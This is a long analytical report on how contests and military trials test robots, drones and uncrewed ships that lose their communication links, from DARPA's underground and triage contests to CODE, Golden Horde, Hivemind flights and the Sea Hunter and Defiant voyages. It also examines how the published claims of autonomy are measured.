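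A find counted only if the report reached the team's base station. A robot beyond radio range had to pass its data through relays or another robot, or drive back. A robot 300 meters beyond the last relay, moving at half a meter per second, would take ten minutes to return to it, so in a 60-minute run it could not deliver anything it found after the 50th minute. If it broke down, the team would lose everything it had found since its last contact. A robot with a 1% chance of breaking down each minute would have about a 60% chance of completing a 50-minute trip.

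Relays shortened the trip back into communications range. Team CSIRO Data61's operators could order a robot to drop a communications node, which extended the network deeper underground, according to *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022). The CTU-CRAS-NORLAB team combined three types of radio, which carried 50 Mbit/s at short range, 1 Mbit/s at medium range and 432 bits per second at long range. The slowest could send a 50-byte report of an object's location in about a second, but a 100-kilobyte photograph would take 31 minutes. The team also used robots as relays, though a robot cannot explore while it stays in place to pass on messages.

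Teams also had to decide what a robot should do when every link failed. Team MARBLE's robots continued the mission and shared their data whenever they came back into range of one another, according to *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023). In the 60-minute run, their supervisor intervened directly only five times across the whole fleet. This is good evidence that the robots needed little help, but each intervention required a working link, so a robot stuck beyond radio range could not have received one.

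*Scientific Exploration of Challenging Planetary Analog Environments* (2023) describes walking robots that follow a different rule. When they lose the signal, they finish their current task before switching to a dedicated lost-signal behavior. A robot that has just begun a 20-minute task may therefore continue for 20 minutes under an order that nobody can cancel. This delay is harmless when the robot is photographing rocks, but may not be when it is armed.

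DARPA encouraged teams to have their robots return but did not require it, so a team would lose little by abandoning one in the deciding run. An army would have to worry about the enemy capturing it. The course's walls also kept the robots inside, so the contest provides little evidence about whether they would stay within an invisible boundary in open country.

### Later contests reward autonomy but leave the link on

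DARPA's next robot rescue contest, the Triage Challenge, began in 2023 and ended in November 2026. Ground robots and drones had to find and assess simulated casualties. The *Systems Competition Rules* (2025) list six kinds of difficulty, such as darkness, rubble and moving obstacles, but no longer include severe limits on communication. DARPA supplied a wireless network that teams could use to steer their robots and receive data.

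DARPA encouraged autonomy through the scoring rather than by restricting the link. On some courses, teams lost points for steering their robots manually. To qualify for the last stage, in which robots worked alongside medics, they had to operate fully autonomously for at least 80% of each required run. In a 30-minute run, that allows up to six minutes of manual control, which a team could save for the hardest moments. A robot could therefore qualify even if it couldn't get through those moments without a link.

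The contest did put more emphasis on keeping robots within bounds than the 2021 final. Teams had to report their robots' positions regularly, and a robot that crossed its geofence was out for the rest of the run. Ground robots also had to stop within 30 seconds of an emergency signal and stay still until an operator took over. The emergency stop is a useful safeguard, but a robot beyond radio range cannot receive the signal.

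Herschbach (2026) reports in *UMD's Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage* that a University of Maryland team won the $1.5 million top prize with drones and robot dogs. The result is evidence that such robots can help medics find casualties with limited steering, but it doesn't show how they would behave if they lost contact.

In late 2025, off-road vehicles from another DARPA program, RACER, drove over complex terrain without human intervention, according to Daigle's *Autonomous "Grand Challenge" program from DARPA reaching endpoint* (2026). The software can also work without GPS or a mapped route, which would help a vehicle whose signals are being jammed. But operators may have had a working link throughout and chosen not to use it.

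### Soldier trials in Latvia and Hawaii

In May 2026, NATO tested ground robots from several companies at Crystal Arrow, an exercise in Latvia with about 2,500 troops. The organizers planned to assess the robots' mobility, data exchange and autonomous functions, according to Jauns.lv's *Беспилотники на земле*.

Military Times' *Near Russian border, NATO grapples with ground robots in combat* (2026) gives the most informative account of the link problems. NATO paid for the reporter's trip. Dense, boggy forest interfered with the control signals of robots that used Starlink satellite internet. Lt. Col. Andris Brūveris, whose battalion played the enemy and used the robots, had to account for tree cover when planning its advance.

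Tree branches that block a satellite signal also hide a robot from enemy drones, so a commander who keeps robots under open sky to preserve the link makes them easier to see. An enemy who knows this can concentrate on watching clearings and roads.

One robot in the exercise, the Ark-1, can carry a 15-kilogram antitank mine at more than 40 kilometers per hour. At that speed it would travel at least 55 meters before a 5-second timer ran out, and more than 650 meters with a 60-second timer. If it then stopped, it might leave the mine in the path of friendly troops.

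Military Times does not report how often the robots lost contact, for how long, or what they did next. Breaking Defense's *Ukraine UGV ‘Simba’ rolls out of the shadows in NATO Baltic exercise* (2026) describes videos of another robot, the Simba, completing night missions after losing a wheel and after a drone hit it. The videos suggest that the Simba is sturdy, but a sturdy vehicle can still have a poor lost-link procedure.

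The US Army tested resupply robots from six companies in Hawaii in November 2026. Soldiers had the largest say in which companies advanced, according to MeriTalk's *Army Plans Up to 6 Autonomous Resupply Agreements*. Officials said some robots lacked mobility or carried their weight too high to stay stable. The companies then had about 45 days to refine their systems before another assessment. The article gives no results on how the robots handled lost communication links.

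Armies appear not to have published detailed findings on control range or behavior after link loss from their trials of remotely operated combat vehicles. One of the few public findings, the Uran-9's short control range in Syria, came from a researcher's conference talk about its use in combat.

### Repeatable contests and realistic trials

A contest gives teams similar conditions and a score, but the result of a single run can depend heavily on luck. DARPA ranked the 2021 finalists on one 60-minute run each. Suppose one team scores 3 points more than another on average, and each team's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 points. The better team would win a single run about 70% of the time, and would have the higher average over 16 runs each about 98% of the time.

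DARPA did average repeated runs in a parallel contest that took place entirely in simulation. It tried each team's software in *m* scenarios, *n* times each, and calculated:

Event score = (1/*mn*) Σᵢ Σⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ

Here *s*ᵢⱼ is the score on attempt *j* at scenario *i*. Averaging reduces the effect of luck, but the result depends on how well the simulator models radio signals underground. CSIRO Data61 instead repeated missions with real robots, and used 16 of those missions to compare robots that had a human operator with fully autonomous ones.

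Soldier trials include conditions that contests leave out, such as an opposing force and operators with only two or three days of training. But this realism can make links look more reliable than they are. Brūveris planned around the trees, so his robots probably lost contact less often than they would on a mission that had to cross the forest. In a contest, the organizer can make every robot enter the dead spots.

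Armies could collect much better evidence cheaply by recording each robot's position, speed and last valid message once a second. Ten robots working eight hours a day for five days would provide 400 robot-hours of data, which analysts could use to map where links failed and measure how long each gap lasted. Organizers could also cut the link to a few unarmed robots, including some on narrow tracks, without warning the soldiers. This would show whether each robot on a track pulled off it before stopping and, if not, how long the soldiers took to move it.

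## Flight trials of cooperating drones without communications

Drones in flight usually keep moving after they lose contact with each other, so the group may drift apart, whereas a ground robot can stop and wait for another to drive back into range. Trials of cooperating drones therefore have to test how the group behaves as well as whether each aircraft can function without its operator.

### How a group can split

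Six drones and an operator have 21 links between them, six connecting the operator to the drones and 15 connecting the drones to one another. If the drones can relay messages, one broken link may not matter, because a message can take another route. The effect of losing links depends on which of the seven can still reach one another.

One drone and its operator are either in contact or not, but lost links can split six drones and their operator into separate groups in 876 ways. Many of these differ only in which drones are in which group. If the drones are interchangeable, only 29 patterns remain, few enough to run in a simulator. If the drones have different sensors or weapons, there are more patterns to test.

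If the operator's link fails but the drones can still reach one another, they can share one picture of the situation, but the operator can't correct it. If the drones lose contact with one another but the operator can reach them all, the operator has to relay their messages or coordinate them by hand. If all the links fail, each drone has only what it knew when they failed and whatever its own sensors detect.

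Relaying also complicates the lost-link timer. Suppose only drone A can reach the operator, and it relays messages to the other five. If their timers count only heartbeats that come directly from the ground station, all five will declare lost link and fly home even though the operator can still reach them through A. If the timers count relayed heartbeats, the group stays together, but losing drone A makes all five timers expire at about the same moment, and all five aircraft may then turn for the same home point.

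### Two groups take the same task

In an invented example, a ridge separates drones A, B and C from drones D, E and F. The operator can reach neither group. Every drone's task list includes photographing a bridge, which no drone has started. Both groups assign each task to the nearest available drone. The drones fly at 20 meters per second.

| Time | A, B and C | D, E and F |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | B is nearest, at 4 km, and takes the task | E is nearest, at 3 km, and takes the task |
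| 100 s | B has 2 km to go when contact returns | E has 1 km to go when contact returns |
| 101 s | B receives E's claim of 3 km and gives up the task | E receives B's claim of 4 km and keeps the task |
| 150 s | B is flying back to its search area | E photographs the bridge |

Every drone followed the rule correctly, but two still set off for the bridge. They settled the conflict by comparing the distances each had recorded when it took the task. The drone with the shorter distance continued, and the other, B, wasted 200 seconds flying out and back. If the groups had stayed apart for another 100 seconds, both drones would have photographed the bridge.

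The recorded distances are useful because they don't change. If the drones compared current distances, they could disagree about which was closer. Suppose B is 2,000 meters from the bridge, E is 1,950 meters away, and reports take five seconds to arrive. Each drone flies 100 meters toward the bridge in that time, so B receives a distance of 2,050 meters for E, and E receives 2,100 meters for B. Both would continue because each would calculate that it was closer. A rule that each drone must give up the task when it hears of another claim would be worse, since both would turn back and neither would photograph the bridge.

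Photographing a target twice only wastes fuel, but a second bombing cannot be undone. Designers could allow a group to attack only if it has at least four of the six drones. Two separate groups cannot both have four, so they could not both attack the same target. But if the drones split into two groups of three, neither group could attack. If an enemy shot down three drones, the survivors could never attack either, because they could not tell whether the others were destroyed or just far away.

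The groups may also have different orders. Suppose the operator briefly reaches drone A after 30 seconds and cancels the bridge task because friendly troops have arrived at the bridge. After 90 seconds, drone E updates its progress on the same task. If the drones reconcile their lists by keeping the newest entry, E's update will erase the cancellation when contact returns. The operator's cancellation therefore has to take priority over a drone's entry, even a later one.

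### CODE and its simulated jamming

DARPA started its Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment program, or CODE, in 2015, according to C4ISRNET's *DARPA claims drone autonomy program an undeniable success* (2019). The agency wanted software that would let one person supervise several existing drones, even under jamming. DARPA (2016) expected the drones to share data and negotiate assignments, both of which require messages. The agency does not appear to have published how separated groups would settle conflicting assignments.

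*Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment*, an archived program description, has the supervisor approve or reject team actions that the drones recommend. The supervisor can do this only with a working link.

The program began in simulation, and its teams selected about 20 behaviors to develop. Shephard Media's *CODE programme moves ahead* describes a plan to fly one or two real drones at first and up to six later. Teams led by Lockheed Martin and Raytheon flew at China Lake, California, in April and May 2017. DARPA then chose Raytheon to finish the software, according to DARPA's *CODE Makes Headway on Collaborative Autonomy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2018).

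The test aircraft was the RQ-23 Tigershark, a light propeller drone. Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) extended TACE, its earlier test system, into the White Force Network, which simulated threats and jamming. *The DARPA CODE White Force Network* (Scheidt, Lutz and Sturim, 2017) explains how the network worked.

Testers placed a simulated jammer on the map. When a drone came within the jammer's range, its radio still worked, but software on board intercepted incoming messages and could delete or delay them before they reached the CODE software. Contact could return when the drone flew out of range.

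The simulated jammer blocked only incoming messages, so a drone near it might still send messages to distant teammates without receiving their replies. In the bridge example, a jammer near B would stop B from receiving E's better claim, while E would still receive B's. Both drones would then continue to the bridge. If the jammer were near E instead, B would still receive E's claim and turn back. Testers would therefore need to try the jammer in both positions.

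Imitating the loss of satellite navigation was harder. The network gave CODE a position with a gradually growing error, but the autopilot kept the true position for safety. The network also adjusted CODE's commands, because the autopilot would otherwise have corrected the error that the testers wanted to study. If the position given to CODE was 300 meters too far east and CODE ordered a flight to a point, the adjusted command would send the aircraft 300 meters west of that point, where a drone with the same navigation error and no accurate backup would end up.

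The test equipment could also accidentally give the drones conflicting information. The network had to supply simulated data more than 50 times a second, because otherwise a drone might act on an outdated update. Engineers had trouble keeping firewall and port settings consistent throughout the flights as well.

In the 2017 flights, a device called the F-Box monitored the aircraft's main control link. If the link was down for longer than a set time, the F-Box disconnected CODE from the aircraft so that established procedures could restore contact. The aircraft therefore did not have to fly under CODE's control through a long, real loss of that link. CODE used a separate radio, so the network could block its messages while the main link stayed on. This setup kept a drone recoverable but left the same uncertainty as any test with a live safety link.

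Scheidt and colleagues, who developed or helped run the tests, conclude that CODE demonstrated the abilities it needed to work without communications or satellite navigation. Their paper gives no success rates, but it describes logs of messages, aircraft movements and distances from jammers, which should be enough to reconstruct how long each simulated outage lasted.

### What CODE did at Yuma

Two later series took place at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes three weeks of ground and flight tests with up to six real and 24 virtual drones. A human commander gave the drones objectives, and they searched for targets and carried out simulated attacks against a simulated air defense system, including on targets that appeared during the mission. Communications and satellite navigation were unavailable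 for "extended periods", whose length DARPA does not give.

Six real Tigersharks flew again in February 2019. DARPA (2019) reports up to 14 additional virtual aircraft and four demonstration runs, in which testers activated virtual targets, threats and countermeasures. DARPA says the group met its objectives even when it had no communications or satellite navigation. Johns Hopkins APL's *APL Researchers Know the CODE to Unmanned Aircraft Program's Success* gives 24 virtual aircraft for the same event. The 2018 series also had 24, so the two figures may have been mixed up.

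According to DARPA, older drones returned to their last programmed mission when they lost contact, while CODE's drones could respond to new information. That ability might have helped the Reaper that crashed in May 2017 with an outdated emergency mission, but only if its software could have detected that the mission was outdated.

Neither account specifies which links the testers blocked. APL says the drones shared information and assigned objectives "with minimal communication" after they lost human help, which suggests some messages still passed between them. If so, in at least part of the test the drones had lost contact with their operator but not with each other. Public accounts don't describe a case in which the group split, assigned the same task twice and later resolved the conflict.

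They also don't count completed tasks or human commands. "Minimal human commands" could mean one order at the start or an order every few minutes. DARPA says one operator could command several aircraft, but the tests needed many more people. In 2017, each Tigershark crew included a pilot, a sensor operator and a mission commander, while others ran the White Force Network and the CODE software. They had safety and testing jobs that a fielded system might not need, so the flights didn't disprove DARPA's claim or test how many people such a system would need.

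Four successful runs are useful evidence that the software could work in the chosen scenarios, but they are too few to establish reliability, even if every run met every objective. The Tigersharks also had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA had in mind. Two groups moving apart at a combined 100 knots would be 17 nautical miles apart after a ten-minute outage. At ten times the speed, they would be 167 nautical miles apart and may no longer be within radio range even after the jamming stops. DARPA scaled the simulated threats to suit the slower aircraft, but that doesn't test whether a fast group can find its missing members.

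In their slides *Experiences in Testing Autonomous Systems*, APL testers D'Amico and Young (2018) did not expect fully autonomous drones in Groups 3 to 5, the Pentagon's larger classes, in the near term. They were more optimistic about small drones and resupply vehicles. They also warned that the software's picture of the world must match the operator's closely enough, which is hard to check when the two cannot communicate.

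DARPA handed CODE to Naval Air Systems Command after the Yuma trials. On 28 October 2020, General Atomics used the software on a jet-powered Avenger drone in an air-to-air targeting demonstration, according to ASDNews' *GA-ASI Demos Government-Supplied Code Autonomy Engine* (2020). The flight is evidence that CODE could run on a faster aircraft, but not that several such aircraft could cooperate after losing contact.

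### The bombs that agreed on targets and missed them

The US Air Force's Golden Horde program tried to make munitions cooperate after release. Its first flight test, in December 2020, used two modified Small Diameter Bombs. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that the bombs established contact with each other after an F-16 released them, and that their seekers detected a satellite-navigation jammer. The bombs checked their preloaded rules of engagement, determined that the jammer was not the highest priority, and together selected two other targets.

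Neither bomb attacked its chosen target. An incorrect software load kept the new guidance commands from reaching the navigation system, so both bombs flew to a fail-safe location. Scott calls the test only a partial success in *AFRL completes first Golden Horde collaborative weapon demonstration*.

The radio link had worked, but a failure occurred inside the bombs after they had agreed what to do. A tester who read only their messages would have seen a successful assignment. A third bomb with the same information might have left both targets alone because its teammates had already claimed them. Drones therefore need to confirm that a teammate is carrying out its task, not just that it has accepted the task. A bomb could do this by reporting that its navigation system has loaded the new coordinates.

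The fail-safe worked in that the bombs had a destination without new coordinates. But people had chosen it before the flight, so it could have become unsafe by the time the bombs arrived, as an old home point can. A glide bomb has little time to receive a correction and cannot return to base.

The Air Force fixed the software fault and tested four bombs on 19 February 2021. Janes reports that the bombs communicated, synchronized and struck several ground targets. AFRL (2021) describes this as a response to a changing battlefield without real-time human intervention. On 25 May, two F-16s released six bombs at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, and AFRL (2021) reported that the test met all three of its objectives. These results are better than the first test's, but there is no public evidence that testers cut the links between bombs in any of the three tests. The failed December test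 ended in a fail-safe, but it was not a lost-link test.

### Hivemind and the demonstrations of 2025 and 2026

The American defense company Shield AI makes Hivemind, software that can fly several kinds of aircraft. Much of the recent public record on cooperating drones concerns Hivemind, and much of that material comes from Shield AI or its partners.

The clearest account of a flight with more than one aircraft is NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft* (2026). In the US Navy test it describes, Hivemind flew two BQM-177A target drones at California's Point Mugu Sea Range on 11 December 2025. A virtual F/A-18 fighter gave them areas to defend, and they responded when two simulated enemy aircraft approached. The drones flew beyond the sight of their remote-control operator, but they may still have been in radio contact.

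Testers could use this setup to test cooperation by blocking messages between the two drones just before an enemy aircraft approached the line between their areas. If both drones chased it, they would leave both areas undefended, and if neither did, it would get through. Because the fighter directing the drones was virtual, testers could also block its messages without endangering a pilot.

Other flights tested whether the software worked on different aircraft. *Autonomy software flight test completed on YFQ-44A aircraft by Shield AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports the first Hivemind flight on the YFQ-44A, one of the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs), uncrewed jets meant to fight alongside piloted ones. In March 2026, Hivemind flew patrol and attack maneuvers on a Northrop Grumman test aircraft, then returned control to the manufacturer's own software (Taylor, 2026, *Mission autonomy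 software flown on autonomous testbed by Northrop Grumman, Shield AI*). Passing control between two programs is a useful test, but each of these flights involved only one aircraft.

According to Taylor in *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software*, General Atomics flew another CCA, the YFQ-42A, for more than four hours while an operator sent it mission-level commands. The aircraft may have operated on its own for long stretches between commands, but, as with the ALMA drone in Sweden, that is different from losing the link.

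The closest thing to a lost-link claim involves a different pair of aircraft, Shield AI's V-BAT, which takes off vertically, and Destinus's Hornet, a fast interceptor and strike drone. RBC-Ukraine, citing Defence Blog, reports that a V-BAT relayed new tasks to Hornets during tests in Oklahoma when jamming affected their direct link to the ground. The account does not make clear whether testers jammed a real signal or simulated the jamming. If it is right, the relay was valuable because it kept the Hornets in contact, but the account does not show what they would do if the V-BAT failed too.

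Shield AI (2026) describes a later test of the Hornet in Segovia, Spain. The drone followed the terrain, accepted new target information in flight and made its final attack maneuver on an operator's command. The company says the test demonstrated a capability for places where direct control is degraded or denied. In the behavior it describes, however, the drone still received messages, and its final attack maneuver depended on one. The company plans a further evaluation of repeatability and reliability.

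*L3Harris and Shield AI complete first autonomous DiSCO EW drone flight* (Singsit, July 2026) reports the first live flight trial of Distributed Spectrum Collaboration and Operations (DiSCO), an electronic warfare system. A first flight can show that the radios, software and aircraft work together, but it is not evidence of what the system does when its own radio contact fails.

In a demonstration at the Navy's Gray Flag 2026 exercise, operators wrote a mission plan, sent it to an MQ-20 Avenger and watched the aircraft carry it out. They did not test the loss of a link. Ceder (2026) reports that the Navy regards the demonstration as a step toward including autonomous aircraft in larger battle plans.

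In October 2026 an F-22 pilot gave a single YFQ-44A broad tactical instructions, which its onboard software turned into maneuvers and simulated combat tasks, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* (2026). If the drone can take commands from both the fighter and a ground station, its software needs rules for conflicting orders and for losing contact with only one of them.

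Later that month, Hivemind flew several CCAs in formation, using tactics for fighting enemy aircraft beyond visual range. Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, calls the flight a first. Comoglio (2026), in *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation*, dates it to 26 October and attributes the claim to Shield AI.

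| Demonstration | Contact that the account describes | Link known to have been cut, and for how long | Who reports success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two BQM-177As, December 2025 | Tasks from a virtual F/A-18 | None | US Navy |
| YFQ-44A with Hivemind, February 2026 | Updates during the mission | None | Shield AI |
| Northrop Grumman test aircraft, March 2026 | Not specified | None | Northrop Grumman |
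| YFQ-42A | Commands from a ground operator | None | General Atomics |
| V-BAT and Hornets, Oklahoma | Tasks relayed by the V-BAT | Direct ground link to the Hornets, reportedly jammed; duration unknown | Shield AI, through press accounts |
| Hornet, Segovia, 2026 | Target updates and an attack command | None | Shield AI and Destinus |
| DiSCO, 2026 | Not specified | None | L3Harris and Shield AI |
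| MQ-20 at Gray Flag, 2026 | A mission plan from operators | None | US Navy |
| F-22 and YFQ-44A, October 2026 | Instructions from the F-22 pilot | None | US Air Force |
| CCA formation, October 2026 | Not specified | None | Shield AI |

The military may have cut links in these or other flights without publishing it, since the results would help an enemy jam the aircraft. But without published results, outsiders cannot treat a product description as a test result. Ceder writes that Hivemind allows drones to fly where communications are compromised, but the BQM-177A flights do not demonstrate this. Defense Daily reports that Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a former Ukrainian government adviser, thinks technology for operating drones with little or no human intervention still falls short of its promise.

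The Air Force has been preparing to test collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) at the Emerald Flag exercise, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Air Force Prepares To Put Its CCAs To The Test*. With four aircraft, testers could block messages between two pairs, let each pair detect the same simulated target, and restore contact before either pair reached the target. They could then repeat the test with contact returning too late for the pairs to coordinate, and record how many aircraft attacked.

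## Sea trials of vessels running for weeks without crew or operator

Most flight trials last no more than a few hours. Navies want uncrewed ships and submarines to run for weeks or months, and these vessels may spend much of that time out of contact because radio can't reach them or their operators have chosen radio silence. Sea trials therefore have to test engines, fuel and navigation as well as the software that takes over when the link fails.

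### Scheduled contact and missed reports

Sound travels much farther through seawater than radio does, but it carries little data and takes two seconds to travel three kilometers. An enemy can also hear it. To report, a submarine usually has to come up and raise an antenna. A ship can use its radio at any time, but transmitting may reveal its position, so its operators may switch off the return link and leave the command link on. The ship can then receive orders without transmitting.

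A 60-second lost-contact timer is useless for a submarine because it would run out a minute into every dive. Operators instead schedule times for the vehicle to report, and start to worry when it misses one. The vehicle may have sunk, but it may also have a broken antenna, be riding out a storm or be staying submerged while a ship passes.

Suppose an underwater vehicle reports every 12 hours. It has a 1 in 500 chance of being lost between reports, and a healthy vehicle has a 5% chance of missing a report. The table gives the chance that the vehicle has been lost, given that it has missed one, two or three reports in a row. The last column assumes that a healthy vehicle's misses come in runs, as they would in a long storm, so that each has an 80% chance of being followed by another.

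| Reports missed in a row | Chance of loss if harmless misses are independent | Chance of loss if harmless misses come in runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 46% | 5% |
| 3 | 94% | 6% |

Three missed reports can be nearly conclusive or almost meaningless depending on the cause, so operators need to know why their vehicles miss reports as well as how often. Waiting for more evidence also makes a vehicle harder to find. After three misses, the last known position is 36 hours old, and a vehicle moving at 3 knots could be anywhere in a circle of nearly 37,000 square nautical miles.

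If an underwater vehicle surfaces, sends its report and receives no acknowledgment, it has no way to determine whether the report arrived. Testers can check what it does next by letting the report through and blocking only the acknowledgment. The vehicle might wait in plain view on the surface, dive and try again later, or end the mission and return to base.

### What has to work while nobody is watching

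Without satellite navigation, a vessel must estimate its position from its speed and heading, and the error grows over time. A submarine close enough to the seabed can measure its speed over the ground with sonar. If its position error is 0.5% of the distance traveled, its estimate will be off by about 670 meters after a day at 3 knots. In deeper water it may be able to measure only its speed through the water, and an undetected half-knot current would then carry it 12 nautical miles off in a day. Surfacing for a satellite fix removes the error but gives the enemy a chance to see the submarine or feed it a false position.

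A surface ship also has to avoid other traffic. A drone ship at 10 knots and a freighter at 20, heading straight for each other, close a gap of five nautical miles in ten minutes. An officer on a crewed ship can radio the other bridge to agree who will turn, but a drone ship that has lost contact with its operators has only its sensors and the collision rules. TWZ's *Crew Optional Designs Could Be Barred By Law From Navy’s Drone Ship* reports that nobody has settled how to protect such a vessel when it sails independently.

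Fuel constrains long voyages less than one might expect. The U.S. Naval Institute reported that Sea Hunter, an American prototype, could sail at eight knots from San Diego to Sydney and back, then on to Yokosuka in Japan, with fuel to spare. The trip would be very roughly 19,000 nautical miles, or 100 days at that speed.

The machinery is more likely to fail first. With nobody on board to repair it, a ship has to work around a fault, for example by switching to a spare pump or shutting down one engine and continuing on the other. Suppose each of two engines fails on average once in 1,000 hours and nobody can restart it. Each engine has a 49% chance of lasting 30 days, and there is a 74% chance that at least one of them will. The second figure would be lower if the engines shared a fuel tank, because dirty fuel could stop both.

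If the fault is too serious to work around, the software must choose how to end the mission. A ship can anchor only in fairly shallow water, so in mid-ocean it would drift. Returning may take longer than the damaged ship can last, since covering 1,500 nautical miles at 6 knots takes more than ten days.

Scuttling keeps a vessel out of enemy hands but is irreversible. A vessel might be programmed to sink itself after missing three contacts in a row. In the example above, a healthy vessel beginning a new series of reports would miss the first three about one time in 8,000 if misses were independent, and about one time in 31 if they came in runs. Testers should try any scuttling rule against long, harmless silences before using it on a real ship.

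### Sea Hunter's Pacific crossings

Sea Hunter is a 132-foot trimaran that the defense contractor Leidos built for the US Navy. In 2018 it sailed from San Diego to Pearl Harbor and back. The Diplomat (2019) gives the distance as more than 8,300 kilometers, or about 4,500 nautical miles.

Leidos called the trip the first such voyage without a single crew member on board, although Seapower reported that people from an escort vessel made very short visits to check the electrical and propulsion systems. The Diplomat said it was unclear whether the ship had needed repairs at sea.

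*The US Navy's Robotic Sea Hunter Warship Uses AI* (2021) says one of Sea Hunter's two engines shut down in nine-foot swells about 1,500 nautical miles from San Diego. *Robots on the High Seas*, a summary of reporting by Fortune magazine, says the ship then spent ten days on the return leg with no input from navigators or mechanics. The figure is plausible, since covering half the round trip in ten days requires an average of about 9 knots, and the ship had been cruising at 10. If the figure is right, the people who boarded the ship must have done so on the way out, or else they only observed.

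Ten days is a respectable run for a prototype, but its crewed escort could have sent a mechanic aboard at any time. The escort probably also changed how other ships behaved, since they would have seen it and perhaps kept clear of both vessels.

Sea Hunter repeated the eastbound crossing in 2026, during the RIMPAC naval exercise. ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos Seahawk, Sea Hunter Demonstrate Navy Capabilities* (2026) reports Leidos's claim that the vessel covered more than 2,000 nautical miles autonomously. Leidos also claims that its vessels and software have logged over 200,000 nautical miles and 14,000 hours of safe autonomous operation. Those hours were accumulated over more than a decade and could in principle consist entirely of day trips. The length of the longest unbroken run would be much more useful for assessing a ship that will be alone for a month.

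### What "98 percent autonomous" counts

The Pentagon's Ghost Fleet Overlord program ran larger ships over longer routes. In 2021 one of them, Nomad, traveled 4,421 nautical miles from the Gulf Coast to the West Coast through the Panama Canal. The U.S. Navy's *Ghost Fleet Overlord Unmanned Surface Vessel Program Completes Second Autonomous Transit* (2021) says that the ship covered 98% of the distance in autonomous mode. Nomad's sister ship, Ranger, had made a similar trip in October 2020.

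Nomad covered the other 2%, about 88 nautical miles, in manual mode. Both ships went through the canal in manual mode, but the canal is only about 44 nautical miles long, half of Nomad's manual distance. The rest may have been in harbors or other crowded water. People are most likely to take over where a mistake would do the most harm, so the 2% probably included some of the hardest navigation of the voyage.

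The percentage also depends on whether the Navy measured distance or time. If Nomad averaged 10 knots in autonomous mode and 5 knots in manual mode, a voyage that was 98% autonomous by distance would be 96% autonomous by time. Neither percentage measures how often people intervened. Manual control for 2% of a 20-day voyage would total 9.6 hours, which could be one canal passage or 576 one-minute interventions.

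A ship in autonomous mode can still be in contact with its operators. The Maritime Executive (2021) reports that sailors commanded the mission remotely from an operations center ashore. They could have sent a new route every hour without taking the ship out of autonomous mode. The percentage of the voyage spent in that mode also covers only steering, so a mechanic could have tended the engines the whole way without lowering it.

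A log of every human input, including steering, radio orders, repairs and visits, would settle most of the uncertainty about how long a vessel ran without human help. The figure to publish would be the longest gap between entries. For Sea Hunter's first voyage, that gap was apparently ten days. The published figures for Nomad are not enough to estimate it.

### A ship with no room for people

DARPA's Defiant, a 180-foot ship designed to operate for up to a year without human intervention, comes closer to removing the crew entirely. It has no passageways or other provision for people, which makes the usual compromise of keeping a few engineers on board in case something goes wrong much harder.

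The long trial came later than planned. In early 2025 DARPA expected a multi-month demonstration that spring (WorkBoat, 2025). An engineer at Serco, the main contractor, told TWZ (2025) that the ship should be on the water in the summer and would then attempt the long trial if everything went well.

DARPA's *NOMARS At-Sea Demo* reports that Defiant reached the Pacific on 4 September 2025 and arrived at Port Hueneme, California, four days later. It had covered more than 1,100 nautical miles from Port Angeles, Washington, in five days. It spent a week at Port Hueneme on tests that included docking by itself and taking on water through a refueling probe with nobody on board. It then sailed about another 1,000 nautical miles and reached Long Beach at the end of the month.

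Engineers modified Defiant over the winter to make it more reliable, and it was back on the water in February 2026. On 27 March it was still in final acceptance trials for improvements to its navigation, perception and machinery-control software. The winter's work suggests that the September voyages exposed weaknesses, although DARPA doesn't list them.

The longest run for which DARPA gives a duration lasted five days, about 1.4% of the year that Defiant is meant to run. DARPA's account leaves out whether an escort followed the ship and whether its operators stayed in contact. Greg Avicola, who manages the program, says that reliability becomes the "new hardest problem" when nobody is on board to maintain the systems.

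### Deployment before the long trial

In October 2026 the Navy confirmed that Seahawk, an improved version of Sea Hunter, had sailed with the aircraft carrier USS Theodore Roosevelt and its escorts. Bloomberg's *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* (2026) reports that the group left San Diego in late September. The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* puts the departure on 8 October. It also quotes a former Leidos executive as saying that every system on Seahawk can run for months without maintenance or a crew.

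The deployment could provide good evidence about that claim if the Navy records every repair. But it is a poor test of isolation, because Seahawk operates within the group's communications network and alongside crewed warships. ExecutiveBiz reports that Seahawk can switch to other communication paths if its main link fails, and that in testing it reached commanded waypoints without GPS. Backup links delay a loss of contact, so testers would still have to cut every link to learn what the ship does without its operators.

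Orca, an 85-foot US Navy submarine drone, would spend far more of its time out of contact, since its planned jobs include laying mines covertly. The Navy accepted the first test vehicle in December 2023 and plans to fund 16 through fiscal 2031, according to ExecutiveGov's *Top 5 UUV and USV Use Cases at the Navy* (2026). That article gives no distances, durations or missed reports from Orca's sea trials. The Navy has reason to keep such results secret, since they would help an enemy work out how long the submarine can stay down and when it has to come up. For now, the best public evidence on long periods underwater without contact comes from research laboratories' records of Autosub and glider missions, which use much smaller vehicles.

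### Thirty days of engine running, by law

The US Congress was worried enough about machinery to require, in a 2021 defense act, that engine systems run for 720 hours, or 30 days, before the Navy could use them on large drone ships. Wilson (2024) reports in *Navy completes congressionally mandated USV engine testing on six systems* that six systems had passed, each running the full time with no human intervention. According to NAVSEA, the Navy's ship-buying command, some of the tests took place in San Antonio, Texas, and Camden, New Jersey.

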